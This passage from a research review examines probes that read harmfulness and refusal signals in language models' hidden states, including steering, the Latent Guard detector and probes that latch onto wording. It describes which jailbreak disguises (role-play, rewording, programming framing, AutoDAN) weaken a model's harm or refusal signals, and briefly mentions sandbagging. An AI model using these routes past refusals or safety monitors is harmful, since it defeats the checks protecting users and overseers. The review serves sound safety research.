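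Llorente-Saguer then subtracted the last-token direction from the hidden states and fitted a new direction to what remained. The AUROC changed by at most 0.02 in the pooled states but fell by 0.19 to 0.40 in the last-token states, including from 0.999 to 0.601 in the Llama model. The test itself causes part of that fall, because subtracting the mean difference gives the two groups of fitting prompts the same average along every remaining direction, which leaves a new linear probe little to use. The stability of the pooled states is more informative, because it means that harm can also be read from directions other than the last-token one. Llorente-Saguer didn't try subtracting the pooled direction and testing the last token.

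Llorente-Saguer concludes that the direction a probe finds is specific to how researchers extract the hidden states and may not be the feature the model uses. The angle between the two directions could also arise because the last-token direction partly reflects whether the model will refuse, in which case the two directions measure different things. The angle alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

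Other reading positions also have problems. Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness mainly at the last instruction token, but a direction fitted there can pick up how the instructions happen to end. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), 84% of the harmful instructions ended in a word, against 19% of the harmless ones, and in 71 training runs the harm scores seemed to be explained by which token came last. A probe that reads only the end of a prompt is also sensitive to text added there. When *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* added 200 harmless tokens to the end of disguised harmful requests, a detector's F1 fell from 86.3 to 81.5. F1 is a score out of 100 that penalises both missed harmful prompts and false alarms.

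Further training can move the direction too. Llorente-Saguer applied the direction fitted in each base model to the instruction-tuned version. In three model families the direction had turned by 17 to 39 degrees, and using the old one lowered AUROC by at most 0.010. In Gemma-3 it had turned by 73 degrees. The old direction still had an AUROC of 0.922, but its detection rate was only 17.5%. A newly fitted direction reached 75.1%, so the information was still present but lay in a different direction. A developer who updates a model therefore needs to test the probe again and perhaps refit it, and a high AUROC is not enough to show that the old one still works.

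### One direction or many

A model might have separate features for fraud, property damage and other kinds of harm instead of a single feature for all of them. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, from weapons to employment scams. Each probe learned to tell 10 prompts of one kind from 10 Alpaca prompts, using the outputs of the attention step in Llama-3.1-8B.

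Shah and colleagues then measured how many independent directions the 55 probes needed. They treated the probes' directions as a collection of arrows and used singular value decomposition, which finds the line that best fits all the arrows, then the best line at right angles to it, and so on. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on measure how much of the collection lies along each line, the effective rank is

$$K = \min\left\{m : \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_m^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_{55}^2} \geq 0.95\right\}$$

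K was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last, meaning that a single line accounted for at least 95% of the total. If the 55 kinds of harm had unrelated directions of equal length, K would be 53.

This is weaker evidence for one general harm direction than it looks, because the design would favour such a result even without one. All 55 probes used the same 10 Alpaca prompts as their harmless examples, so anything that distinguishes those prompts from the harmful collection would push every probe the same way. The 55 categories also include tax planning and lobbying, which are hardly harmful in the same sense as weapons. The words that scored highest on the weapons probe at one layer included "terrorism" but also "Halifax" and "the". The shared direction may therefore represent harm, the style of the collection, or both.

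A single direction also doesn't contain all the information that the probes can use. When Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the hidden states and trained a new probe, average accuracy fell only from about 90% to 87%. In Llorente-Saguer's similar test on pooled states, probes fell close to chance on two of four models. The results may differ because the studies removed different directions. Llorente-Saguer removed the mean difference itself, which nearly guarantees a fall, whereas Shah and colleagues removed a trained probe's direction, which can leave much of the mean difference in place.

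Steering along the shared line did affect Llama's behaviour. Without steering, 89% of its replies to JailbreakBench prompts were safe. Pushing its hidden states away from harm raised this to 100% at the best setting, with a small loss of accuracy on a general knowledge test. It also cut the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated attack that repeatedly rewrites a prompt, from 94% to 50%. In Qwen2-7B, however, AutoDAN succeeded every time with or without steering.

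Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, avoided the problem of shared harmless prompts by using matched pairs. One pair, for example, asks for a plan to grow either illegal cannabis or heirloom tomatoes in a hidden indoor operation. They wrote 100 such pairs for each of 11 categories of harm and computed a mean-difference vector v for each category. A mixed set of pairs gave a general harm direction g, scaled to length 1. They then removed the general part from each category's vector:

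$$r = v - (v \cdot g)\,g$$

If harm had only one direction, the remainder r would represent only the topic, such as drugs or hatred. Park and colleagues tested this by adding r to the hidden states of harmless requests and asking the model whether each request could cause harm. In all three models, the remainders for hate and adult content made the model answer "Certainly" much more often. Four other categories, including physical harm and privacy violations, had smaller effects, and the remaining five had little or none. The order of the categories was nearly the same across models, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

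The most plausible picture is a shared harm component, with extra components for some categories, but the evidence has two limitations. Park and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful request and answered the harmless one, so their vectors may include refusal as well as harm. They also compared the remainders with random directions only in a separate test, which measured whether the remainders strengthened the general harm signal in later layers. The remainders usually did so more than random directions did, so two directions can be at right angles in one layer and still be connected by later computation.

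A detector that uses a single direction fitted mostly to requests about weapons and fraud could miss part of what marks hateful requests as harmful. An average score over all categories would hide this weakness.

### How the harm score changes with depth

The rising harm scores in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* come from four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. The study fits a separate direction for each layer and records the cosine between that direction and the hidden state of the prompt's last token. A small classifier then labels each prompt using seven properties of the resulting curve, such as its final height, how steadily it rises and the layer where it first crosses a threshold.

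Using the shape of the curve as well as its final height improves classification slightly. With OLMo2-7B, the full classifier had an average F1 of 89.3 over eight collections of prompts, against 87.8 for the final height alone. But F1 was still 79.9 with random directions in place of the harm directions, so much of the result doesn't depend on finding a harm direction.

The study did not include a lexical baseline. The closest comparison is a classifier on token embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the first layer processes it. It scored 84.7 with OLMo2-7B. However, the paper elsewhere describes this classifier as using the last layer, so it may not be a valid stand-in for a word-only classifier.

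The rising curve is hard to interpret without a proper baseline. If the model has to process a disguise before it can detect the harm, as the study argues, jailbreaks (requests disguised to get past a model's safety training) should cross the threshold later than undisguised harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B they crossed it earlier, at layer 7 on average compared with layer 14, possibly because the probe detects the style of jailbreaks, which are common in its training data.

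The direction is different at every layer, so the rise also doesn't show one feature growing stronger. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros, 2026) measured how much such directions change across layers in four models with up to 4 billion parameters, using social media posts about self-harm rather than requests. Directions in neighbouring layers had average cosine similarities of 0.76 to 0.92, but the average was only 0.14 to 0.38 between the first and last thirds of the network. A direction fitted early in the model would therefore be a poor probe near the end.

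The depth at which harm becomes readable depends on the harmless prompts in the comparison. When Balani and Panda used AdvBench and Alpaca, the best layer was 13 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and 3 of 32 in Aya-Expanse-8B. With XSTest, where the harmful and harmless prompts look alike, the best layer was 23 in Qwen and 20 in Aya. Llorente-Saguer also fitted directions on AdvBench and Alpaca, and found AUROCs above 0.92 from the early layers onwards in three of the four model families. Early layers seem to be enough when the two groups of prompts look different, and harder comparisons need more processing.

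Qwen2.5 was the exception in Llorente-Saguer's results. The usual probe, which measures distance along a line, fell below 0.80 AUROC between layers 2 and 20. A score based on angles stayed above 0.95, so those layers still contained information about harmfulness.

Choosing a later layer may help a probe read meaning, but it doesn't prevent the probe from relying on wording. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the identity of individual tokens is hardest to read around the middle of a model and becomes easier again in later layers. Wang and colleagues also found that probes in the first, middle and last layers all did much worse on unfamiliar data.

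### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe can detect harmfulness in a model's hidden states even when the model doesn't use that information to refuse. In the abliterated models, the probe's AUROCs were between 0.974 and 0.991, but the models still answered harmful requests.

Removing harm directions has had mixed effects in models that do refuse. Shah and colleagues removed all 55 of their harm directions from five layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and the share of safe replies rose from 89% to 91%. If the model needed those directions to recognise harm, its replies should have become less safe. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* removed a harm direction from a single middle layer of the same model, and refusals of jailbreaks fell from 94.5% to 61%. It reports no comparison with removing a random direction, so the fall may not be specific to the harm direction.

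Besides, the best direction for a probe may be the wrong one to push. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

The μ terms are the average hidden states of texts with and without the concept, Σ describes how much hidden states vary among texts of the same kind, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, the result is the mean difference. As λ gets smaller, the formula gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot for unrelated reasons, which helps a probe but not necessarily steering. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was either the mean difference or closer to it than the best direction for probing.

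Reading also carried over between models better than steering did. When a probe was moved to another model through a map fitted on neutral text, it achieved 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of that model's own probe. In 11 of 12 model pairs, the steering direction kept less of its effect than the probe did. Sadeghi and Becker did not test harm, but if harm behaves the same way, an excellent probe could have little effect when used for steering, even in a model whose replies depend on information about harm.

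## Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A probe trained to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones may instead detect whether the model is about to refuse. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful prompts and 5 of 100 harmless ones. A score based only on whether the model will refuse would then separate the two groups with an AUROC of 0.95.

Directions fitted to such data have the same problem. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* computed a harm direction and a refusal direction in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. At the end of the instruction, where the two sets of examples overlapped, the directions were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.977. The harm direction from that position had a cosine similarity of only 0.16 with a refusal direction from a later token.

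Llorente-Saguer's probes also worked in models with the refusal direction removed, so refusal can't fully explain why probes succeed. But it may still be part of what a probe detects in an ordinary chat model.

### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues identified this direction in 2024, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They averaged the model's hidden states for harmful instructions at the template tokens that follow the instruction, and subtracted the average for harmless ones. From the resulting directions, they chose one whose removal stopped the model from refusing and whose addition triggered refusals.

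Neither operation shows what the direction represents. A model might refuse to give a cake recipe because the added direction makes it treat the recipe as dangerous, or because the direction makes it produce a refusal without judging the recipe dangerous. The way Arditi and colleagues computed the direction doesn't settle this either. They compared harmful prompts with harmless ones and named the direction after its effects. As Zhao and colleagues note, other researchers often assumed that it represented harm and used it to predict whether a request was harmful.

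Later work has also cast doubt on whether there is only one such direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models along 11 refusal directions and found that the typical wording of the refusal depended on the direction. Some refusals, for example, cited the model's inability to act. According to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), even five dimensions don't fully capture refusal when non-safety refusals are included.

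*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) shows how much a model's reasons for refusing can differ. It strengthened 250 features linked to refusals of harmful content in Gemma-2-9B, and the model refused 8 of 50 ordinary questions. Strengthening 250 features linked to a different kind of refusal, in which the model cites its own nature, produced 7 refusals. Random features of matched strength produced none in 150 trials. With the first set of features, the model refused a question about learning Spanish because "Learning a language is a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor," while with the second it replied that a language model can't personally learn.

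The first reply mentions danger. This could be because the model's judgement about Spanish changed, or only because the model tends to mention danger when refusing. To separate these explanations, researchers need a situation where judging a request harmful and refusing it lead to different words.

### Four groups of requests

Zhao and colleagues observed that removing the template tokens after a harmful instruction made chat models refuse much less often. This suggested that refusal forms at those tokens, after the model has read the whole request. They therefore compared hidden states at the last instruction token with those at the last template token.

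They sorted direct, undisguised requests into four groups: harmful and refused, harmless and answered, harmful but answered, and harmless but refused. In the first two groups the model behaved as intended, so their average hidden states served as reference points. One way to place any other request x is to compare its hidden state h(x) with both averages:

$$\Delta(x) = \cos\big(h(x), \mu_{\text{harmful, refused}}\big) - \cos\big(h(x), \mu_{\text{harmless, answered}}\big)$$

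A positive Δ means the request lies closer to the refused harmful requests. Suppose a model answers "I want the apple tree next door gone by spring and nobody must know. What works?" but refuses "How to kill a Python process". If the hidden states reflect harm, Δ should be positive for the tree request and negative for the Python question, and the signs should be reversed if the states reflect whether the model refuses.

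Requests tended to group by harmfulness at the last instruction token, but at the last template token they grouped by whether the model refused. Zhao and colleagues also checked neighbouring tokens and found that both kinds of exception grouped by harmfulness in every model only at the last instruction token.

This is some evidence that hidden states at the last instruction token reflect more than alarming words. Models often refuse harmless requests because they contain such words, as Röttger and colleagues found with Llama 2. If the hidden states reflected only those words, these requests should lie among the harmful ones, and they don't. But answered and refused harmful requests may still share topics or a style that harmless requests lack.

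Zhao and colleagues raise another explanation for the grouping at the last template token. The hidden states there might still reflect the model's judgement of harm, but that judgement might be wrong. The model might answer the tree request because by that point it has misjudged it as harmless, and refuse the Python question because it has misjudged it as harmful. The groups would be in the same positions under either explanation, so Zhao and colleagues used steering to distinguish between them.

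### Asking the model whether a request could cause harm

Zhao and colleagues computed a harm direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last template token. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals could not distinguish them. Their question about possible harm, which the model answers with "Certainly" or "No", can. Zhao and colleagues report the following pattern in this reply-inversion test:

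| Request | Change to the hidden states | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | No |
| Harmless | Add the harm direction | Certainly |
| Harmless | Add the refusal direction | No |
| Harmful | None | Certainly |
| Harmful | Subtract the harm direction | No |
| Harmful | Add the refusal direction | No |

In the last row, adding the refusal direction makes the model deny that a harmful request could cause harm, which is the opposite of what a signal of harm should do. The harm direction does more than push the model towards agreement, because it also makes the model refuse without the extra question. A change in how the model judges the request explains both the agreement and the refusal.

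It is less clear what the refusal direction represents. After Zhao and colleagues summarised the work on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work shallowly, by producing words that models use to refuse. If so, the test separates judging harm from a tendency to produce those words, and a deeper decision to decline could still involve both.

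The two directions also have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. This is weak evidence that they represent different concepts, because Zhao and colleagues took them from different tokens, and because Llorente-Saguer's two harm directions were also far apart despite coming from the same layer.

The steering result is stronger evidence, although it did not hold for Llama-3.1-8B in the controlled test from *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*.

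Zhao and colleagues also found that harm directions vary more between kinds of harm than refusal directions do. A model could therefore represent fraud and violence somewhat differently and still refuse both through much the same direction, so a consistent refusal signal across categories is not evidence that its harm signal is equally general. The variation in harm directions fits Park and colleagues' finding of extra harm signals for some categories.

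### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues used their findings to build a detector called Latent Guard, which reads the chat model's own hidden states and needs no separate safety model. It works in three steps:

1. Run known harmful and harmless instructions through the chat model, and save their hidden states at the last instruction token.
2. Use these to locate a harmful cluster and a harmless one.
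3. Label each new request according to the cluster its hidden state is closer to.

Latent Guard reads the request before the template tokens, so it should depend less on whether the model is about to refuse. This matters most for requests the model would answer.

The first tests therefore used disguised requests that had succeeded in getting harmful answers. Of the requests that used persuasion, Latent Guard labelled 75% correctly in Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3 labelled 17.8% correctly. A detector that only picked up whether Qwen2 was about to refuse should have missed most of these requests, because Qwen2 had not refused them.

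The 75% score doesn't measure false alarms, because every request in that test was harmful and a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Zhao and colleagues separately tested harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, and report that Latent Guard did particularly well on these too. These are suitably hard examples, but a working filter also has to handle ordinary requests.

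Latent Guard's advantage also seems limited to prompts disguised in certain ways. In Llorente-Saguer's comparison, which used mostly direct requests, Llama Guard 3 caught far more harmful prompts than Latent Guard.

Zhao and colleagues also trained models to accept harmful instructions, as someone might do to disable a model's safety training. This changed the models' replies but hardly changed the signal of harm. A company that lets customers retrain its models could therefore keep using a detector based on that signal. The detector would not help with models that people run on their own computers, because those users could switch it off.

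### When a model detects harm but still answers

*SafeDepth* found a similar gap in versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that save computation by skipping some layers for some tokens. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, a probe at layer 20 classified the prompt as dangerous, but the model still gave a harmful answer. The rate would probably be lower in the ordinary model, since one layer-skipping version gave harmful answers to 42% of a collection of disguised requests, compared with 8% for the ordinary model.

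In a further test, the researchers changed whether a single later layer processed the prompt. Skipping one layer turned six refusals into harmful answers, and running a layer that the model had skipped turned one harmful answer into a refusal. The other 170 refusals did not change to answers. Later layers can therefore determine whether a model acts on a signal of harm, although changing just one layer rarely changed whether the model refused.

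The effect of skipping layers also depends on when the model skips them. Restoring all the layers while the model read the prompt cut harmful answers to the disguised requests from 42% to 10%. Restoring them only while it wrote the reply cut the rate to 36%. This fits the idea that the decision to refuse forms before the reply begins. But restoring the layers during reading also raised refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts from 12% to 28%, so part of the gain came from the model refusing more in general.

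In one example, the researchers inserted the hidden state from a request about exploiting security flaws into a request about repairing them, at the final token of the prompt. The model began, "I am not capable of providing tutorials", but then explained how to make the repairs. A random replacement of the same size had no such effect. The inserted state made the model sound as if it was refusing without changing its task. This is a single case, but it shows how a refusal signal can act separately from the model's understanding of a request.

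In all these cases the model still marked the request as harmful. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, tested whether disguising a request can also remove this harm signal. They measured the harm signal at the last instruction token and the refusal signal at the last template token in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using three kinds of disguised request that had obtained harmful answers. Asking the model to play a character lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal in place. Rewording the request lowered the harm signal, and presenting it as a programming task lowered both.

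These results qualify those of Zhao and colleagues, who found that the harm signal stayed strong for some disguised requests. A detector that uses only this signal could catch the role-play requests but would probably miss many of the others. The model also answered the reworded requests even though the refusal signal stayed active, so a high score along the refusal direction doesn't guarantee a refusal.

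A model may still recognise the harm in a request that scores lower along a harm direction. Chua and colleagues fitted their direction to direct commands from AdvBench and harmless messages from ordinary chats, so it may partly reflect the style of AdvBench. If so, a harmful request written as a programming task would score low even if the model represented it as harmful along some other direction. They suggest including disguised requests when fitting the direction, which would help to test this.

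The signals of harm often returned once the model began to reply. Chua and colleagues fitted separate directions to the first 32 tokens of replies. Replies to role-play and reworded requests resembled ordinary harmful replies along these directions, while replies to programming tasks showed a weaker signal. By then the model is processing harmful text it has written itself, which may be much easier to recognise than a disguised request. Chua and colleagues measured each kind of reply at the token where its signal peaked, which makes the recovery look stronger than an average would.

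In Llama-3.1-8B, the harm and refusal directions were most similar around layer 12 of 32 and separated in the late layers, especially between layers 20 and 28. A probe in the middle of the model could therefore mix the two signals even if a probe nearer the end would separate them.

Developers need to know whether a model has lost the signal of harm or failed to act on it. According to *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), they should repair the link from the signal to refusal if the signal is intact, but they need more or better safety data if it is missing. Developers can't tell from a model's refusal rate which problem it has. The study used a probe to try to distinguish the two problems, but withdrew the result because the probe did not meet the study's standards.

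### Whether refusal normally depends on the harm signal

Steering shows that a harm direction can change a model's judgement, but the added push may be unlike anything that happens when the model reads an ordinary request. A closer test copies differences that arise naturally. Researchers run a harmful request and its harmless twin through the model, copy part of the hidden state from one to the other, and see how much the refusal signal changes. They can then compute the share of the full effect that one part carries:

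$$R = \frac{\text{change from copying one part}}{\text{change from copying the whole difference}}$$

If copying everything moves the refusal signal by 10 points and copying only the component along the harm direction moves it by 3, then R is 0.3.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* applied this test to three models. It compared a harm direction with a broader set of directions for moral content, fitted to texts about right and wrong.

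| Model | R for refusal, harm direction only | R for refusal, moral directions | R for moral judgement, moral directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The harm direction therefore carries a substantial part of the difference that leads to refusal, which is better evidence than steering provides that the models normally use this direction. But in OLMo and Qwen, most of the effect passes through something other than the harm direction. The models differ in how closely refusal follows moral judgement. In OLMo, adding more moral directions kept improving the transfer of judgement but not of refusal, whereas in Llama the two transferred about equally well.

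The evidence is limited because the OLMo test used only 42 pairs and the Qwen test only 19. The tests also measured a refusal signal inside the model rather than actual refusals. In a separate test, OLMo refused only about 17% of even the most serious requests, so the signal may have had little influence on its replies.

Removing the refusal direction confirmed the contrast between OLMo and Llama. In OLMo, refusals fell from 25% to zero, but the accuracy of its moral judgements barely changed. In Llama, that accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions left it at about 75%. Judgement and refusal may therefore rely on separate signals in some models but not in others.

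Models seem to learn to recognise harm before they learn to refuse, which may explain why the two are often only loosely linked. OLMo's base version had only a faint precursor of the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.155 to the direction in the finished chat model. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) found that harmfulness was already readable in base models, while instruction-tuned models had a refusal signal that was stronger and more specific to harmful prompts. The MLP blocks, which transform each token's representation separately, produced this signal. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) also traces refusal to MLP blocks, in late layers. Safety training may thus attach refusal to harm signals that the model already has, without ensuring that every such signal leads to refusal.

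Some of those signals may reflect wording. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, found that individual words pushed eight models towards or away from refusal, whether or not those words carried the meaning of the request. Adding a single alarming word to a harmless prompt could make a model refuse. Replacing the most alarming word with a milder synonym made models more likely to answer both harmless and harmful prompts.

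Zhang and colleagues measured these effects just before the reply, so their results show that refusal depends on wording, but not whether the harm signal does. If refusal depended only on a harm signal that stayed the same when the wording changed, a synonym would make no difference. Either the harm signal also responds to particular words, or the words affect refusal by another route. The OLMo results make another route plausible, since two-thirds of the effect on refusal did not pass through the harm direction.

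The reply-inversion test can't distinguish between these explanations. The harm direction may reflect vocabulary, so adding it to a request for a cake recipe might give the model the same signal as a few alarming words would. The model could answer "Certainly" because the request resembles the harmful examples in wording, even if the model has no general feature for harm. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to vary the wording of requests independently of their harmfulness.

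## Whether probes respond to meaning or to wording

Most harm probes learn from prompts whose wording varies with their harmfulness, sometimes in trivial ways. For example, AdvBench prompts end with a full stop, but almost no Alpaca prompts do. This difference alone separated Llorente-Saguer's copies of the two collections with an AUROC above 0.99.

A small example shows how such a difference affects a probe. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 if the request is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. The second is 3 if the prompt ends in a full stop and 0 if it doesn't. All the harmful training prompts end in full stops and none of the harmless ones do, so the two averages are (1, 3) and (0, 0). The mean-difference direction is

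$$w = \frac{(1, 3)}{\sqrt{1^2 + 3^2}} \approx (0.32,\ 0.95)$$

and it gives these scores:

| Prompt | Hidden state | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with a full stop | (1, 3) | 3.16 |
| Harmless, with a full stop | (0, 3) | 2.85 |
| Harmful, without a full stop | (1, 0) | 0.32 |
| Harmless, without a full stop | (0, 0) | 0 |

With a threshold of 1.58, halfway between the two averages, the probe classifies every training prompt correctly, but it misses every harmful request without a full stop and flags every harmless request with one. The model in this example represents harm perfectly in its first number, but the probe relies mostly on the second because that number differs more between the two groups.

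Machine learning researchers call this shortcut learning, where a classifier learns a feature that happens to correlate with the label in the training data. Two common checks don't reveal it. The probe does well on held-out AdvBench prompts because they end in full stops too. When fitted to random labels, it fails just as a sound probe would, because random labels are unrelated to both punctuation and harm.

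Either stripping the punctuation or balancing it across the two groups removes this shortcut. If half the prompts in each group ended in full stops, the averages would be (1, 1.5) and (0, 1.5), and the direction would be (1, 0), so punctuation would no longer affect the score. Researchers can't strip topic, vocabulary and sentence form from a prompt in the same way, so they have to balance them in the training data or test the probe on prompts where they no longer correlate with harm.

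### Probes that fail on unfamiliar collections

Wang and colleagues trained probes on seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, using the hidden state of the last token in the last layer. They trained each probe to distinguish Alpaca prompts from one of two collections of harmful prompts, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They tested the probes on three collections not used in training: Dolly, which contains harmless instructions, and HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain harmful ones. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the seven models, in per cent.

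| Harmful training prompts | Familiar data | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100 | 79.2–87.6 | 10.5–30.5 | 12.1–43.4 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4 | 89.0–95.2 | 0–7.5 | 0.4–15.2 |

HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so a probe's accuracy on them is the share it flags as harmful. One probe flagged none of the HarmBench prompts. In six of the seven models, the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged a smaller share of HarmBench prompts than of the harmless prompts in Dolly.

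These results seem to contradict Llorente-Saguer's, whose probes transferred well to HarmBench. A likely explanation is that Wang and colleagues trained their probes on harmful questions and tested them on harmful commands. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the collection that BeaverTailsEval comes from as pairs of questions and answers, and ForbiddenQuestions, as its name indicates, consists of questions. The harmless examples, from Alpaca, are largely instructions. A probe trained on such data can learn to classify questions as harmful and commands as harmless, and it will label AdvBench's direct commands as harmless. Llorente-Saguer's probes could not learn this shortcut because their training sets, AdvBench and Alpaca, both consist mainly of commands.

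The two studies also used different measures: Wang and colleagues report accuracy, and Llorente-Saguer reports AUROC. Suppose that in the example above the second number is 3 for a question and 0 for a command. A harmful command then scores 0.32 and a harmless command 0. Both are below the threshold of 1.58, so the probe's accuracy on harmful commands is 0%. Its AUROC is still 1, because every harmful command scores higher than every harmless one. The two probes could therefore have learned much the same thing about harm, even though Wang and colleagues report near-zero accuracies and Llorente-Saguer reports high AUROCs.

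Neither study tested this explanation by training a probe on harmful and harmless questions together. The studies also differ in their models and in how they read the hidden states. Reading only the last token may make the problem worse, because the last token of a question is often a question mark. The choice of layer matters less, since Wang and colleagues' probes on earlier layers also missed most AdvBench prompts.

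They also trained a naive Bayes classifier, which counts only words and short word sequences. On familiar data its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%, close to that of the probes. The probes' success on familiar data is therefore not evidence that they detect anything beyond wording, although two classifiers can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

### Harmless requests in the form of harmful ones

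In a more direct test, Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while preserving its grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that responds to meaning should flag only the original.

In Gemma-3-4b, a probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca was 99.0% accurate on the original data and 24.4% accurate on the swapped prompts. All the swapped prompts are harmless, so the probe wrongly flagged about three quarters of them. Across three models and several training sets, the probes wrongly flagged between 63% and 92% of these prompts. Logistic regression and a small neural network did about as badly as the standard probe, a support vector machine.

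A mismatch between questions and commands can't explain this result, because the swapped prompts have the same form as the harmful prompts the probe learned from. The probe must have learned something more specific about how AdvBench phrases its requests. But it flagged nearly all the originals and only three quarters of the swapped versions, so the content also had some influence.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o rephrase the swapped prompts without making them harmful. The share that the probes correctly left unflagged rose to between 82.7% and 100%, which confirms that the false alarms depended on phrasing. A probe that flags only AdvBench's phrasing would also pass this test, so the result is not evidence that the probes recognise harmless content. Another weakness is that the swapping instructions asked GPT-4o for harmless words that look or sound like the originals, which can produce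 odd requests. A probe may treat these differently from ordinary ones.

### What happens when the telltale words are gone

*The Illusion of Intent* (2026) removed the words that best predict whether a prompt is harmful. In several models, the AUROC of its probes then fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. Random scoring would give 0.5, so these probes still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, but they usually score the harmless ones higher. Reversing the sign of their scores would give an AUROC above 0.90.

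A probe can rank reworded harmful prompts below harmless ones if a few words account for most of the harmful prompts' original scores. Suppose harmful prompts score 5 on average and harmless ones score 2, and those words contribute 4 of the 5 points. Without them, the harmful prompts score 1 on average, below the harmless ones. A filter with a fixed threshold would then do worse than guessing.

The result is weaker evidence against probes if deleting words also removes the harm, as deleting "kill" from "How do I kill my neighbour's apple tree?" would. For a fairer test, *The Illusion of Intent* also uses pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that share their vocabulary but differ in purpose. Ordinary probes showed further weaknesses on these pairs, while a probe trained on such pairs did substantially better in a pilot study.

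Similar losses occur with other kinds of probe. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) examined probes for bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Their AUROCs fell by 8 to 38 points once the researchers filtered out text that gave the behaviour away. A probe for those behaviours might detect something the text doesn't reveal, but a probe for harmful requests must depend on the text, because it is the only evidence the model has about what the sender is asking for.

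### Probing a model that has learned nothing

An untrained model is a useful control because it can't represent the meaning of a request. Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi (2026) used this control in *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*. They studied OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training, starting with one that had random weights. At each of 39 checkpoints, they computed mean-difference directions for seven kinds of harm, such as violence and financial crime, using up to 1,000 harmful prompts per kind from BeaverTails and harmless prompts from Alpaca.

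The directions already had AUROCs of about 0.9 near the start of training. Even a network with random weights gives each token its own vector, so prompts with different words have different hidden states, and a probe can learn which words go with the harmful collection. Much of a high AUROC on familiar data may therefore come from differences in wording that a probe can detect before the model has learned anything.

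Pace and colleagues next had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different vocabulary without changing their meaning. For some kinds of harm, the AUROCs from early in training fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy violations, they stayed near the maximum even in the untrained network, so the rewriting must have left other clues. The final chat versions also had high AUROCs on the rewritten prompts. These high scores prove little for violence and privacy violations, but for the other kinds of harm, the rise over training suggests that the model learned something beyond the original vocabulary.

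The swapped prompts from Wang and colleagues were a stricter test because each harmful prompt has a harmless counterpart with the same structure. On these prompts, probes on the untrained network scored close to chance, and AUROC rose during training. When Pace and colleagues used the rephrased harmless versions instead, early AUROCs were high again because the harmful and harmless prompts differed in sentence structure.

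These directions came from similar data to the BeaverTailsEval probes that missed most of AdvBench, but they became better at ranking AdvBench and HarmBench prompts above harmless prompts of the same form. This supports the idea that the probes tested by Wang and colleagues had learned something about harm, and that sentence form pushed the harmful commands below the threshold.

In the untrained network, the directions for violence, drugs and financial crime were already closer to one another than to the direction for privacy. Similar directions for different kinds of harm can therefore reflect shared vocabulary, which also weakens some of the evidence for a general harm direction. Steering gave better evidence of what the model had learned. Pace and colleagues could not reliably control the finished chat model's refusals with the earliest directions. Directions from about 100,000 training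 steps onward had modest but predictable effects.

### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

Schwarz examined how to tell harmful requests from legitimate ones about the same dangerous subject, which is the problem that matters most for a filter. Language models drafted 450 pairs of requests, and Schwarz reviewed every pair by hand. The requests in each pair share a topic and have a similar form but differ in the action requested. The harmless requests include legitimate analysis, content moderation, research and authorised security work. The pairs form four separate sets, and the main results come from a set of 70 pairs.

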